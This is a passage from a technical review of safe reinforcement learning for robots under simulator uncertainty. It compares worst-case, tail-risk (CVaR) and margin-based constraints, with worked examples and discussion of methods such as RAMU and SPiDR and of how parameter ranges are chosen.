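where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 observations and δ = 0.1, ψ is about 0.51, so the worst case may redirect a quarter of the probability to the most expensive next state. Halving ψ takes four times as many observations. An engineer can have a sensible opinion about whether friction might be 0.4, but hardly about whether ψ should be 0.51.

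Some real conditions change during an episode. Floors have wet patches and motors heat up, and a set that holds friction constant would miss both. A rectangular set that contains all the simulators covers these cases as well as the constant ones, so a policy that meets the budget for the rectangular set also meets it in every simulator. However, the policy earns less reward, and researchers have proposed intermediate sets to reduce this loss. For example, an s-rectangular set lets the worst case vary between states but not independently for each action in a state.

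### The first algorithms

Russel and colleagues minimize the worst-case objective plus λ times the worst-case excess over the budget, where λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier. They define one set of worst-case dynamics for the objective and another for the safety cost. They argue that a real system can follow only one trajectory, so the algorithm can use either set for both, depending on whether performance or safety matters more.

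This choice weakens the constraint in the algorithm they print. The algorithm simulates episodes under the dynamics that are worst for the objective and updates λ with the safety cost of those episodes. If different dynamics are worst for safety, the updates to λ don't account for them. Their test was a stock-keeping problem with uncertain demand, where they compared the distributions of returns but did not show whether the policy kept to its safety budget.

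Mankowitz and colleagues train separate networks to estimate the worst-case future reward and the worst-case future cost, and they raise a single λ whenever the worst-case cost exceeds the budget. One version of their objective applies the worst case to both reward and cost, while the other applies it only to cost, for systems in which a change in the dynamics affects safety much more than performance. In their simulated tests on six control tasks, both versions handled altered dynamics better than methods without a worst case.

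Their uncertainty sets come from physical changes, such as a longer or heavier pole, which are close to what domain randomization varies. But the update takes the worst possible next state at each step, so it may use a long pole at one step and a short one at the next, even though a real pole's length stays the same. The rectangular set therefore adds extra caution even for parameters that can't change.

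Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that both algorithms measure the worst case correctly but then improve the policy as if the worst-case dynamics were fixed, when those dynamics depend on the policy. For example, the worst case may be a slippery floor for a robot with a long stride but a grippy floor for one that shuffles, because its feet catch. An update that ignores this change may not improve the policy.

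Wang, Miao and Zou's robust primal-dual method uses the true gradient of both worst-case values, each under its own worst dynamics, and alternates between updating the policy and λ. It caps λ at 2 / (ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the slack with which some policy is known to satisfy the constraint. If γ is 0.99, the cap is 200 for a slack of 1 and 2,000 for a slack of 0.1. Under their assumptions, they prove that the method converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint for all dynamics in the set, but not that it is the best such policy.

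One uncertainty set, the contamination model, assumes that the system follows the nominal dynamics with probability 1 − δ and can jump to any state with probability δ. Training then needs only the nominal simulator, because the worst-case future cost is (1 − δ) times the usual expectation plus δ times the future cost from the worst state. But with δ = 0.05 and 50 decisions a second, a walking robot would have to plan for a jump to its worst possible state two or three times a second.

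### When no multiplier gives the right policy

Multipliers work for an ordinary budget because of strong duality, which means that the highest reward within the budget equals the lowest value, over all λ, of the best achievable J − λ(C − d). Training with the right λ then leads to the right solution. The usual proof combines reward and cost into a single number per step, r − λc, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. With worst-case values, this combination fails if the dynamics that minimize reward differ from those that maximize cost. For example, a robot pushing a cart may be slowest on thick carpet but collide most often on a polished floor, and no single floor produces both worst cases.

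Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove with a two-state example that strong duality can fail, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. Their example can be adapted to a robot that either works or pauses. Each working step earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of motor wear. While working, the policy requests a one-step pause with probability q, and the request succeeds with probability m. The robot works for a share 1/(1 + qm) of all steps. The engineers know only that m lies between 0.1 and 1, and the budget allows an average wear of 0.95 per step.

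Reward is lowest when every request succeeds (m = 1), and wear is highest when most requests fail (m = 0.1). The last column is the combined score, reward − λ(wear − 0.95), with λ = 5.5.

| Request probability q | Worst-case reward | Worst-case wear | Within 0.95? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | no | 0.725 |
| 0.526 | 0.655 | 0.950 | yes | 0.655 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | yes | 0.725 |

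The best policy within the budget is in the middle row, but no λ gives it the highest score. Below 5.5, the policy that never pauses scores highest and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Above 5.5, the policy that always requests a pause scores highest and gives up more reward than necessary, so λ falls. The difference between 0.725 and 0.655 is the duality gap. If the engineers knew m, reward and wear would be the same number for every q, and the gap would disappear.

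The reason is that a coin toss between two policies at the start of an episode gives the same average reward and cost as some policy that randomizes at each step when the dynamics are known, but with several possible dynamics, one such policy generally can't match the coin toss under all of them. In the example, a coin toss would close the gap. A fleet in which 55 percent of robots always request a pause and 45 percent never do has a worst-case average wear of 0.95 and a worst-case average reward of 0.725. However, 45 percent of the robots would then run above the limit permanently, which is the kind of averaging that the worst-case constraint should prevent.

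Training can fail even when the right λ is known. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, construct a case with two possible dynamics, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. Improving the objective under the first raises the cost under the second. At one poor policy the two effects cancel, so the combined gradient is zero even though a better policy exists.

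### Methods that avoid the multiplier

Ma and colleagues drop λ and adapt CRPO, an earlier algorithm for ordinary budgets, to use worst-case values. The algorithm checks the constraint before each update. If the cost is too high, the update only reduces the cost, and otherwise it only increases the reward. In the pausing example, a policy that never pauses has a wear of 1, so updates raise q until the worst-case wear drops to about 0.95. Reward updates then lower q again, and q settles near 0.526.

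They prove that the method converges to an approximately optimal policy within the budget under certain conditions, and that it is as fast as the best possible method for ordinary constraints if the uncertainty set is small enough. They test it in a grid world and on a task where a car has to climb a hill, both much simpler than controlling a walking robot. They also point out that a multiplier method may still reach the best policy in a particular problem even when there is a duality gap.

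Kitamura and colleagues took a different route in 2024 with the epigraph form, which turns the search for the highest reward into a series of yes-or-no questions. For a target reward y, let

M(y) = min over π of max( y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d )

If M(y) is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the budget, so the next target is higher. Otherwise, the next target is lower. In the pausing example, the search starts at 0.5 (feasible), then tries 0.75 (infeasible), 0.625 (feasible) and 0.6875 (infeasible), and converges to 0.655. Each gradient update follows only the larger of the two terms, so the reward and cost gradients never cancel.

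The paper claimed in 2024 to give the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but its erratum acknowledges that the main result is incorrect. The epigraph form still describes the problem correctly. The mistake was in the proof that small gradient steps always find the minimum in M(y), which can have local minima that are not global. Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding a near-optimal policy under worst-case constraints is NP-hard even if the set of dynamics is rectangular, which keeps the worst-case cost easy to compute.

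Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with five constraints. It still reached policies within the budget in every setting, including one with five possible dynamics, which is the setting most like a set of five simulators. Multiplier methods failed to do so in some settings.

How much the hardness results matter in practice depends on the parameter range. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient steps work for worst-case problems without a separate budget if every policy has exactly one worst version of the dynamics. With a finite list of simulators, this means that the same simulator is worst for every policy. If ice is the most dangerous floor for every gait, engineers can measure cost only on ice and return to an ordinary budget. The difficulties start when the most dangerous simulator changes with the policy. Even then, engineers can check a finished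 policy in all N simulators. A failed search may produce a policy that earns less reward than it could, or no acceptable policy at all, but it doesn't make an unsafe policy pass the check.

### Ranges that no policy can satisfy

The worst-case constraint may also be impossible to satisfy, because the range need only include one parameter value at which no policy meets the budget. For example, a biped on a floor with almost no friction will fall whatever it does.

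Even if some policy keeps within the budget at each parameter value, there may also be no single policy that does so at all of them. Suppose a robot has to brake before a ledge and its motor strength is uncertain. With a weak motor, it needs a braking command of at least 0.8 to stop in time, but with a strong motor, any command above 0.5 tips it over. A policy without memory has to choose one command, so it fails in one of the two simulators. A policy with memory could test the brakes well before the ledge and adapt, provided the test itself is safe.

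A multiplier can't clearly show that a budget is infeasible. If the lowest achievable cost on one floor is 40 and the budget is 25, the multiplier for that floor rises by at least 0.15 at each update and passes 150 after 1,000 updates. One knee contact on that floor then outweighs 150 units of reward. Because all simulators share one policy, the robot may move too cautiously on every floor and still exceed the budget on the worst floor.

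The published guarantees don't cover this case. Wang, Miao and Zou assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one is safe, with a margin, under all dynamics possible at the start. An engineer has to check that such a policy exists. One test is to switch off the reward and train only to reduce cost, at each extreme of the range separately and then across the whole range. If the cost stays at 40, the budget of 25 probably can't be met, though a failed training run doesn't prove it.

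For a wheeled robot, standing still usually has zero cost at every parameter value, so the problem is feasible however wide the parameter range is. An overly wide range then produces a robot that keeps to its budget but barely moves.

### How defenders answer the charge of caution

Defenders reply that an infeasible result is useful because engineers learn from it, before deployment, that no single controller can stay within the budget over that range. In the same situation, the average constraint could still be satisfied if the floor where the budget can't be met were rare enough, and nobody would notice the problem. Engineers who know about it can improve the sensors, raise the budget openly, or rule out some sites.

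They can also answer the example of the delivery robot, which the worst-case constraint slowed down everywhere because of one icy floor in a hundred. The robot may be able to recognize ice after a few steps. If recognition incurs a cost of 5 and careful walking afterwards adds 20, the total on ice is 25, which is within the budget. The robot can then walk at 1.5 metres a second on all other floors, for an average of about 1.49. If recognition incurs a cost of 10, the total rises to 30, which exceeds the budget, so the robot has to start every episode slowly until it knows the floor. How much the worst-case constraint slows the robot therefore depends partly on how much cost the policy incurs while identifying its surroundings.

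Defenders also have an advantage in the dispute over μ, because drawing friction uniformly or on a logarithmic scale changes a policy's average cost but not its highest cost. Engineers therefore don't have to justify a probability for each floor, though they do have to justify the end points of the range. If they lower the bottom of the friction range from 0.4 to 0.3 and keep the top at 1.5, the new values make up only about 8 percent of uniform draws and have a correspondingly small influence on the average. Under the worst-case constraint, however, they can determine how the robot walks on every floor.

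## The view that an average constraint needs a safety margin

Under the worst-case constraint, the most slippery floor in the range determines how the robot walks everywhere, and finding the best policy can be NP-hard. Some researchers therefore keep an average constraint, which is easy to estimate and enforce during training, and make it stricter. One way is to average only over the parameter values where the cost is highest. Another is to raise the recorded cost wherever the simulators give different predictions of what happens next.

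### Averaging over the worst part of the range

Banks and insurers measure rare, large losses with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and the same measure works for costs across simulators. Sort the draws from the training distribution μ by expected cost, keep the most expensive share α, and average the cost over that share alone. A tail-risk constraint keeps this average within the budget:

maximize E[J(π, ξ)] subject to CVaR_α[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d

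The policy from the three-floor example has a cost of 5 on the grippy floor, 10 on the normal floor and 45 on the slippery one. If the floors are equally likely, its tail risk depends on α as follows.

| Share α | Floors that count | CVaR | Within the budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | slippery | 45 | no |
| One half | slippery, half of normal | 33.3 | no |
| Two thirds | slippery, normal | 27.5 | no |
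| Three quarters | slippery, normal, a quarter of grippy | 25 | just |
| All | all three | 20 | yes |

In the second row, the worst half of the draws consists of the slippery-floor draws, which are a third of all draws, and enough normal-floor draws to make up the remaining sixth, so the result is (45 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/6) / (1/2). A share of 100 percent gives the average constraint, and a very small share gives something close to the worst-case constraint.

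A policy that passes the test at share α exceeds the budget on less than that share of the training distribution, because otherwise its average cost over the worst α of the draws would exceed the budget too. The average constraint allows a cost of ten times the budget on up to a tenth of the draws, whereas a tail-risk constraint at 10 percent allows it on at most a hundredth.

Training doesn't have to sort anything, because CVaR also has a form that contains only an average:

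CVaR_α[C] = min over v of ( v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / α )

Here v is a threshold, and the formula adds to it the average cost above the threshold, multiplied by 1/α. For α = 2/3 and v = 10, only the slippery floor exceeds the threshold, by 35, so the formula gives 10 + (35/3) / (2/3) = 27.5. Any other threshold gives the same number or a larger one. A training method that adjusts v together with the policy can therefore temporarily overstate the tail risk, but it can understate it only through sampling error.

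Sampling error matters more here than for a plain average, because selecting the highest estimates favors those that are high by chance. If 16 parameter settings all have a true cost of 20, and each estimate has the standard error of 2.5 from the earlier example, the four highest estimates average about 23.

The tail also depends on μ, although less than the plain average does. If the slippery floor makes up only a tenth of the draws and the other two floors split the rest, the worst third consists mostly of draws from the normal floor. The average cost of that third is 20.5, so the policy passes. To protect a rare condition, engineers have to choose a share no larger than its probability under μ, so they need to estimate that probability.

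### A tail average inside the learning rule

The constraint above applies the risk measure once, to the cost of whole episodes. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies it at every step instead. Its method, RAMU, changes how training predicts future cost.

Many training methods fit a network Q(s, a) that predicts the total discounted cost from state s onwards if the policy takes action a now. They use the Bellman equation, in which this total equals the cost of the current step plus the discounted total from the next state:

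Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

The average covers the possible next states s′ and the policy's next action a′. RAMU considers many possible versions of the dynamics, called transition models, and computes this average separately under each of them. It then combines the results with a risk measure ρ, which gives more weight to the bad ones:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × ρ( E_p[Q(s′, a′)] ), with the model p drawn from μ

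The same rule, applied to reward, gives more weight to models with low future reward. An ordinary constrained method then trains the policy on both predictions.

CVaR is one choice for ρ, but Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform in their experiments, which gives every outcome some weight. Suppose five models predict future costs of 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40 after the same action. The plain average is 22. With a setting of 0.75, the Wang transform gives the predictions weights of about 6, 10, 15, 23 and 46 percent, from lowest to highest, and the result is about 29. CVaR over the two highest predictions gives 32.5.

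Both measures add a margin to the average prediction. The margin is zero when all the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions spread out. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the Wang transform with a setting of 0.75 equals the average plus 0.75 standard deviations, and CVaR over the worst tenth equals the average plus about 1.75 standard deviations.

### Why the reweighting is a robust method

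Queeney and Benosman prove that their update solves a distributionally robust problem, in which an imagined opponent chooses the models' probabilities, within limits, to make the outcome as bad as possible. For CVaR, the opponent can multiply any model's probability by at most 1/α.

The three floors show why the two descriptions agree. At a share of two thirds, the opponent can multiply each floor's probability by up to 1.5, from a third to a half. It does best by putting half the probability on the slippery floor and half on the normal one, for a cost of 45/2 + 10/2 = 27.5. At a share of one third, it can triple the slippery floor's probability and reach a cost of 45. Both costs match the table.

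The equivalence saves a great deal of computation. The worst-case methods of Mankowitz and colleagues search for the most harmful dynamics at each update. For a risk measure, the solution to this search is already known, so the method only needs to sort the predictions and apply fixed weights, without training a second network to find harmful dynamics.

The update has the same drawback as rectangular sets, because the opponent can choose again at every step. For the robot with the off-centre load, a tail average over whole episodes gives the true total of 22, while a tail average over the worse half at every step gives 40, which is impossible.

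### Why one simulator is enough

Each RAMU update needs several predicted next states for the same state and action. Queeney and Benosman get them by randomly perturbing the single next state that the training simulator returned, rather than by using several simulators. If a foot moved 2 cm in the simulator, the perturbed versions might have it move 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 or 2.2 cm. The method evaluates Q at each perturbed state, sorts the results and computes the weighted average. Training uses one simulator and doesn't randomize friction or mass.

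This means the method needs little computation, but engineers have to express their uncertainty as a perturbation size, which is as hard to judge as the size of a rectangular set. The relative perturbation is also the same for a foot that swings freely and a foot that lands on ice, unless the engineers make it depend on the state.

As and colleagues credit RAMU with strong results on a simulated benchmark but object that it lacks formal safety guarantees. The equivalence theorem does guarantee that the policy is robust to every permitted reweighting of the models in μ. But reweighting can't add a model that the perturbations never produced, so the guarantee doesn't cover a real system outside that collection. As and colleagues add that RAMU suits only methods that learn a predictor like Q from one step to the next. They consider RAMU compatible with domain randomization and suggest combining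 them.

### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, starts from the gap between simulation and reality. On their project page, they describe their aim as a safe method that practitioners can use "without reinventing the wheel". SPiDR relies on an upper bound on the real cost, which they derive in two steps.

The first step compares a simulated episode with a real one through mixed episodes, which follow simulator ξ for the first k steps and the real system after that. The episode is entirely real at k = 0 and becomes entirely simulated as k grows. Let V be the future cost on the real system. Raising k by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected cost by γ^(k+1) times the difference between the average of V(s′) over simulated next states and its average over real ones. Adding up these changes over all k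 gives the difference between the simulated and the real cost.

The second step limits each change. Let L be the most that V can rise per unit of distance between two states, and let D be the distance between the simulated and the real next state. When next states are random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. No single change can then exceed γ^(k+1) × L × D. Averaged over all simulators, this gives

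real cost ≤ E[C(π, ξ)] + γL / (1 − γ) × (average of D over the states visited in simulation)

The average gives earlier steps more weight, in line with the discount. It is over the states that the policy visits in simulation, so finding out where to evaluate D doesn't require running the robot.

Small errors add up quickly. Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulated next state is off by 1 mm on average, and moving 1 cm closer to a ledge raises the future cost by 1, so L is 100 per metre. The extra term is then 99 × 100 × 0.001 = 9.9, a large part of a budget of 25.

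As and colleagues turn the bound into a constraint by adding a penalty to the cost of each step. The penalty is proportional to D, the largest distance between any simulator in the range and the real system. The constraint on the average penalized cost has the usual form, so ordinary solvers can handle it. If a policy's average penalized cost is within the budget, so is its real cost.

In theory, this margin is at least as strict as the worst-case constraint. Nobody knows beforehand which simulator is closest to the real robot, so a penalty that is certain to be large enough has to allow for any of them being the closest. The policy that costs 45 on the slippery floor would then have a penalized average of at least 45 and fail. The margin does make training easier, because engineers need only one multiplier and one pooled average. They can make the requirement milder only by choosing a smaller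 penalty, and then the proof no longer covers the whole range.

### A three-state example

As and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system with three states, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The system starts at 0, and its first step takes it to 1 or 2, where it stays forever. Every step at position 1 earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while position 2 gives neither. The policy chooses once, at the start, between a risky action that makes position 1 more likely and a cautious one.

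In every simulator, the cautious action leads to position 1 with probability 1/2 and the risky action with probability 1/2 + ε. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A system that reaches position 1 accumulates a discounted cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so each action's expected cost is 9 times its probability of leading to position 1. The budget is 5.4.

| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost | Simulated cost plus margin | Within 5.4 after the margin? |
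|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | no |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | yes |

Ordinary domain randomization chooses the risky action, which has the higher reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the real system, the action's cost is 6.3.

The future cost is 10 from position 1 and 0 from position 2. The positions are one unit apart, so L is 10. Turning the simulated next-state distribution into the real one requires moving a probability of 0.1 over a distance of 1, so D is 0.1 at the start and zero afterwards. The bound therefore adds a margin of 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 for either action. With this margin, only the cautious action passes, and the bound is exact in this example.

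Constraining the tail risk or the worst case over the range would not have helped, because the simulators in the example are all identical and the risky action has a cost of 5.4 in each. A risk measure protects against unfavourable draws from the range, but the margin in the bound also covers an error that every simulator shares.

As and colleagues define the penalty for a single step as γL/(1 − γ) times the distance, which is more than the bound requires. A discounted total already sums the penalties over an episode, so γL times the distance is enough. In the example, their factor would add 9 instead of 0.9, and neither action would pass. This is safe but far too strict, and at γ = 0.99 the penalty would be a hundred times larger than necessary. The difference has little practical effect, because the method replaces the whole constant with a weight that engineers tune.

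### Disagreement in place of the unknown distance

Engineers can't compute D, since that would require the real dynamics. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement among simulators. For a given state and action, n simulators with different parameters each predict a next state, s₁ to s_n. The disagreement is the sum of the variances of its coordinates:

v(s, a) = Var(first coordinate of s₁, …, s_n) + … + Var(last coordinate of s₁, …, s_n)

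Suppose a robot plants a foot at speed, and simulators with grippy, normal and slippery floors predict that the foot will slide at 0, 0.1 and 0.8 metres a second. The mean is 0.3 and the variance is about 0.13. While the foot is in the air, friction has no effect, so the three predictions agree and the variance is zero. The penalty therefore applies when the unknown parameter affects the predictions.

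The training cost of a step is c(s, a) + κ v(s, a), where κ is the penalty weight (λ in the paper, the usual symbol for the Lagrange multiplier).

1. Take as input the weight κ, the distribution μ and a starting policy.
2. Draw N parameter settings from μ, one for each training simulator. For each of them, draw n further settings, which form its ensemble.
3. Start an episode in all N training simulators in parallel.
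4. At each step, let the policy choose an action. The training simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
5. Give the same state and action to the n simulators in the ensemble, and let each compute one next state.
6. Compute v from these n predictions, add κ × v to the cost and record the step.
7. Continue the episode from the training simulator's own next state, and discard the ensemble's predictions.
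8. Pass the records to any method that solves a CMDP, which updates the policy and, if it uses one, the multiplier.

Only steps 5 and 6 and the extra draws in step 2 differ from ordinary domain randomization with a budget. With 4,096 training simulators and ensembles of eight, each time step requires 32,768 extra simulated transitions. These run in parallel on a graphics processor and lengthened training only slightly in the paper's tests. For a policy that works from camera images, As and colleagues compute the disagreement from the simulator's state, such as positions and speeds, rather than from the images.

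The same ensembles could serve a tail-risk constraint, but the two methods use them differently. RAMU measures how much the future cost differs between models, so a disagreement that can't lead to harm adds no margin. SPiDR uses the variance of only the next state, so its penalty is the same whether the foot slides towards a wall or across an empty hall. That variance also adds up squared quantities with different units. Joint speeds in radians per second are larger numbers than body heights in metres, so they can dominate the sum unless engineers rescale the coordinates.

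### Why not simply lower the budget

A simpler margin would be to train with a budget of 15 when the real limit is 25. As and colleagues regard this as a penalty that is the same in every state. It tightens the constraint by the same amount where the simulators are accurate and where they are unreliable.

Suppose a warehouse robot incurs cost in two ways, by overloading its motors when it lifts boxes and by skidding in fast turns. Simulators with different friction values give the same cost for lifting but different costs for skidding. A budget of 15 limits the total cost from both, so the robot may well lift fewer boxes and keep taking fast turns if the turns earn more reward per unit of cost. A disagreement penalty raises the cost of the turns only.

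A very low budget also makes training harder. As and colleagues note that common solvers struggle when the budget is zero, and in their race car work, one such solver failed to converge to a policy within the limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem about the penalized cost is sound if the penalty is at least as large as the bound requires. Whether κ × v is that large is a separate question, and As and colleagues answer it with a second theorem. With high probability, it says, the largest distance between any simulator and the real system satisfies

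D ≤ C₁ v + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The constants don't depend on the policy, and ε now measures how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the randomized simulators. The theorem requires a bounded state space, real dynamics close to that average, and a minimum spread among the predicted next states in every state.

The requirement that the real dynamics be close to the simulators matters most, because the margin was supposed to account for the distance between them. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is infinite if the real system can reach a next state to which the simulators give zero probability. Simulators without random noise give zero probability to any outcome that their parameters can't produce. A foot that sinks into wet carpet in a way that no friction value reproduces would therefore violate the assumption. As and colleagues argue that a small ε is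 plausible because engineers choose the parameter range from knowledge of the real system, but this can't be checked in simulation.

The assumption that predictions have a minimum spread can also fail. As and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions are all identical, the variance underestimates any mismatch, but they consider the assumption mild because real systems have process and sensor noise. However, the variance comes from simulated predictions, and many physics simulators always return the same next state for the same state, action and parameters. If only ground friction varies in such a simulator, the predictions for a robot in mid-air are identical.

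The weight κ has to grow very quickly as the spread approaches zero. Suppose the state space is 10 units across, ε = 0.01, and the predictions are on average at least 0.1 from their mean. Following the proof and ignoring the terms that shrink with n, κ has to be about 34 times γL/(1 − γ) in the paper's version of the penalty. If the minimum average distance is 0.01, the factor is over 1,500.

The terms that do shrink with n can also be large. The proof treats the state space as finite. For 1,000 states, an ensemble of eight and 90 percent confidence, the square-root term alone is more than thirty times the width of the state space, which is the largest possible distance. The theorem therefore shows how disagreement and mismatch can be related but doesn't certify a margin computed from eight simulators. In their conference presentation, As and colleagues accurately call ensemble disagreement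 "a good heuristic".

### Parameters that training never varied

The variance reflects only the parameters that engineers randomize. If they randomize motor strength but leave friction at its nominal value, the simulators will all predict the same result for each foot placement, and v will not rise when the real floor has half that friction. Effects that the simulator leaves out do not raise v either.

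The three-state example is an extreme case, because its simulators are identical and still produce a variance. The next position is 1 or 2 at random, which gives v = 0.24 for the risky action and a higher value, 0.25, for the cautious one. This variance comes from the randomness of the system itself, not from the mismatch between simulated and real probabilities, so it would stay the same if the real probabilities were 0.2 higher than the simulated ones instead of 0.1.

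A weight of κ = 3.6 works in this example, but engineers would have to know the real probabilities to choose it, and then they would not need a penalty. At that weight, the cautious action meets the budget, with a penalized cost of 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, and the risky action does not. At κ = 1, a policy that takes the risky action 73 percent of the time meets the penalized budget, but its real cost is about 6.06. At any weight above 3.6, no policy meets the budget.

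The defence is that disagreement caused by some parameters can also show where errors in others would matter. As and colleagues examined v for a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. The variance was generally larger for stronger pushes, and for any push it peaked when the pole was near upright, where small differences in force lead to very different movements. A change in the pole's length would matter most in the same place. A penalty based on motor strength can therefore keep the policy away from states where other errors would be harmful too. In their simulated tests, SPiDR stayed within the budget when they varied several parameters that had been fixed during training.

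This works when instability amplifies all errors alike. It is less convincing for errors that matter even in otherwise stable states. For example, a robot walking slowly across a smooth floor is stable at any motor strength, so the penalty is small, but an unmodelled patch of oil can still make it fall.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The value of κ can't be calculated from the theory because L and D are unknown. As and colleagues recommend choosing it with a procedure whose last step takes place on the real system.

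1. Record v during training, averaged over states and time, to find its order of magnitude.
2. Choose a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself, assuming that the highest cost of a step is about 1.
3. Train a policy for each weight. Test the policy with the largest weight on the real system, then reduce the weight until the measured cost closely matches the budget.

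If v is typically about 0.02, the second step suggests weights around 50. The scale of the weight differs greatly between systems. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a weight of 0.6 kept the cost within the budget for every range of motor strengths tested, with some loss of reward. On the real race car, the weights tested ran from 45 to 65, and 45 was enough.

The third step seems to contradict the claim that SPiDR is safe on first contact with the real system. As and colleagues reply that the first deployment is safe if the initial weight is large enough, and that engineers can choose such a weight from prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. The later trials only recover performance lost to the large weight. On this account, the search starts below the cost budget and moves up toward it, which is an advantage over starting with no margin and adding one after an accident.

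The reply still depends on someone recognizing a large enough weight before the first trial. The rule in the second step doesn't solve this, because it compares the penalty with the cost, not with the gap between simulation and reality. An accurate simulator and a poor simulator of the same robot could show the same disagreement, and would then get the same weights. Choosing a much larger weight for safety may make the penalized budget infeasible, and then the theorem no longer applies to the policy that training returns.

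The later trials also carry some risk, because they stop where the measured cost is close to the budget. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, as in the earlier examples, the average of ten trials has a standard error of about 13. A policy with a true cost of 35 would appear to meet a budget of 25 about one time in five. Engineers who lower the weight in several stages run this risk each time they accept a result. They can reduce it by running more trials or by stopping well short of the budget, which adds another safety margin.

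## The view that the choice of range matters most

Some researchers regard the choice of parameter range as the main safety decision, because average constraints, worst-case constraints and safety margins all depend on it. If training covers friction from 0.4 to 1.5 and the real floor has a friction of 0.25, a robot can fall on that floor even though its policy satisfies the worst-case constraint.

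Making every range very wide doesn't solve this. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes wide ranges as a common way to compensate for unknown parameters, and the resulting policies as robust but inefficient. Under a worst-case constraint, an overly wide range can also make the budget impossible to meet. Under an average constraint, it can hide a problem, because adding grippy floors lowers the average while the cost on the slippery floor stays at 45.

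### Ranges set by hand

The most direct method takes a measured or documented value for each parameter and adds a tolerance. An engineer might weigh the robot, look up the motor's strength and tolerance on its data sheet, and measure friction on the floors where the robot will work. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) varies four parameters uniformly within 10 percent of their nominal values. A single percentage is convenient, but the real uncertainties usually differ between parameters. A scale may give the robot's mass to within 1 percent, while friction can differ by a factor of two between rooms.

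Measurements also tend to understate the extremes. If an engineer measures friction on 20 floors and uses the lowest value as the end of the range, the chance that the next floor is more slippery than all 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent, even if it is in the same kind of building. The range therefore has to extend below the lowest measurement, and the engineer has to judge how far.

Separate tolerances for each parameter also produce combinations that can't occur. A robot with a heavy load on its back has a higher centre of mass, but independent draws will sometimes pair a heavy load with the centre of mass of an empty robot. A worst-case constraint then has to hold for a machine that doesn't exist. Engineers can avoid this by drawing the load first and calculating the centre of mass from it.

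Manually set ranges also go out of date. In earlier work, an OpenAI team had spent months tuning the ranges for a policy that made a robot hand turn a block to a series of requested orientations. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, report that this policy had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but the same policy achieved 4.0 after changes to the hardware. Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, also describe choosing ranges as often a matter of trial and error.

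### Ranges fitted to real data

Recordings from the real robot can replace some of this guesswork. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and the simulated hand while both moved freely, then adjusted the simulator to match the joint positions as closely as possible. This gives a single best value for each parameter. To get a range, engineers can adjust the centre and spread of the training distribution μ until the simulated states resemble the recorded ones.

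Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, object that resemblance is only a proxy for what engineers want, which is a policy that does well on the real system. They propose to optimize for that directly. If φ stands for the centre and spread of the training distribution, the problem has two levels:

choose φ to maximize J_real(π_φ), where π_φ is the policy that maximizes E[J(π, ξ)] with ξ drawn from μ_φ

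The inner level is ordinary domain randomization. The outer level tests each trained policy on the real system and uses the result to choose the next distribution parameters, φ. The method was tested by transferring policies between two simulators, with the second standing in for reality. The search started from a default distribution centred on the first simulator's values. For a simulated one-legged robot with nine varied parameters, the optimized distribution raised performance in the second simulator by 102 percent on average over five training runs, and by at least 28 percent in each. For a two-legged robot with 15 parameters, the average gain was 80 percent and the smallest was 19 percent. These are large gains from changing only the distribution, though the default was deliberately uninformed.

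A budget is easy to add to the outer level as the constraint C_real(π_φ) ≤ d, but it is much harder to enforce, because each step of the search runs a policy with an unknown cost on the real robot. Matching recorded states is safer in this respect, since engineers can make the recordings with a slow controller they already trust.

However, recordings from a slow controller contain less information. A foot slips only if the ratio of its sideways push to the load it carries exceeds the friction coefficient. If that ratio never goes above 0.3, a recording without slips shows only that friction is at least 0.3, and the true value could be 0.4 or 1.2. The range is then widest for friction, the parameter that matters most to a faster policy.

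*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that uses recorded data to decide when a range is wide enough. The method trains several critics, which are networks that predict future reward.

1. Collect a small dataset from the real system in advance.
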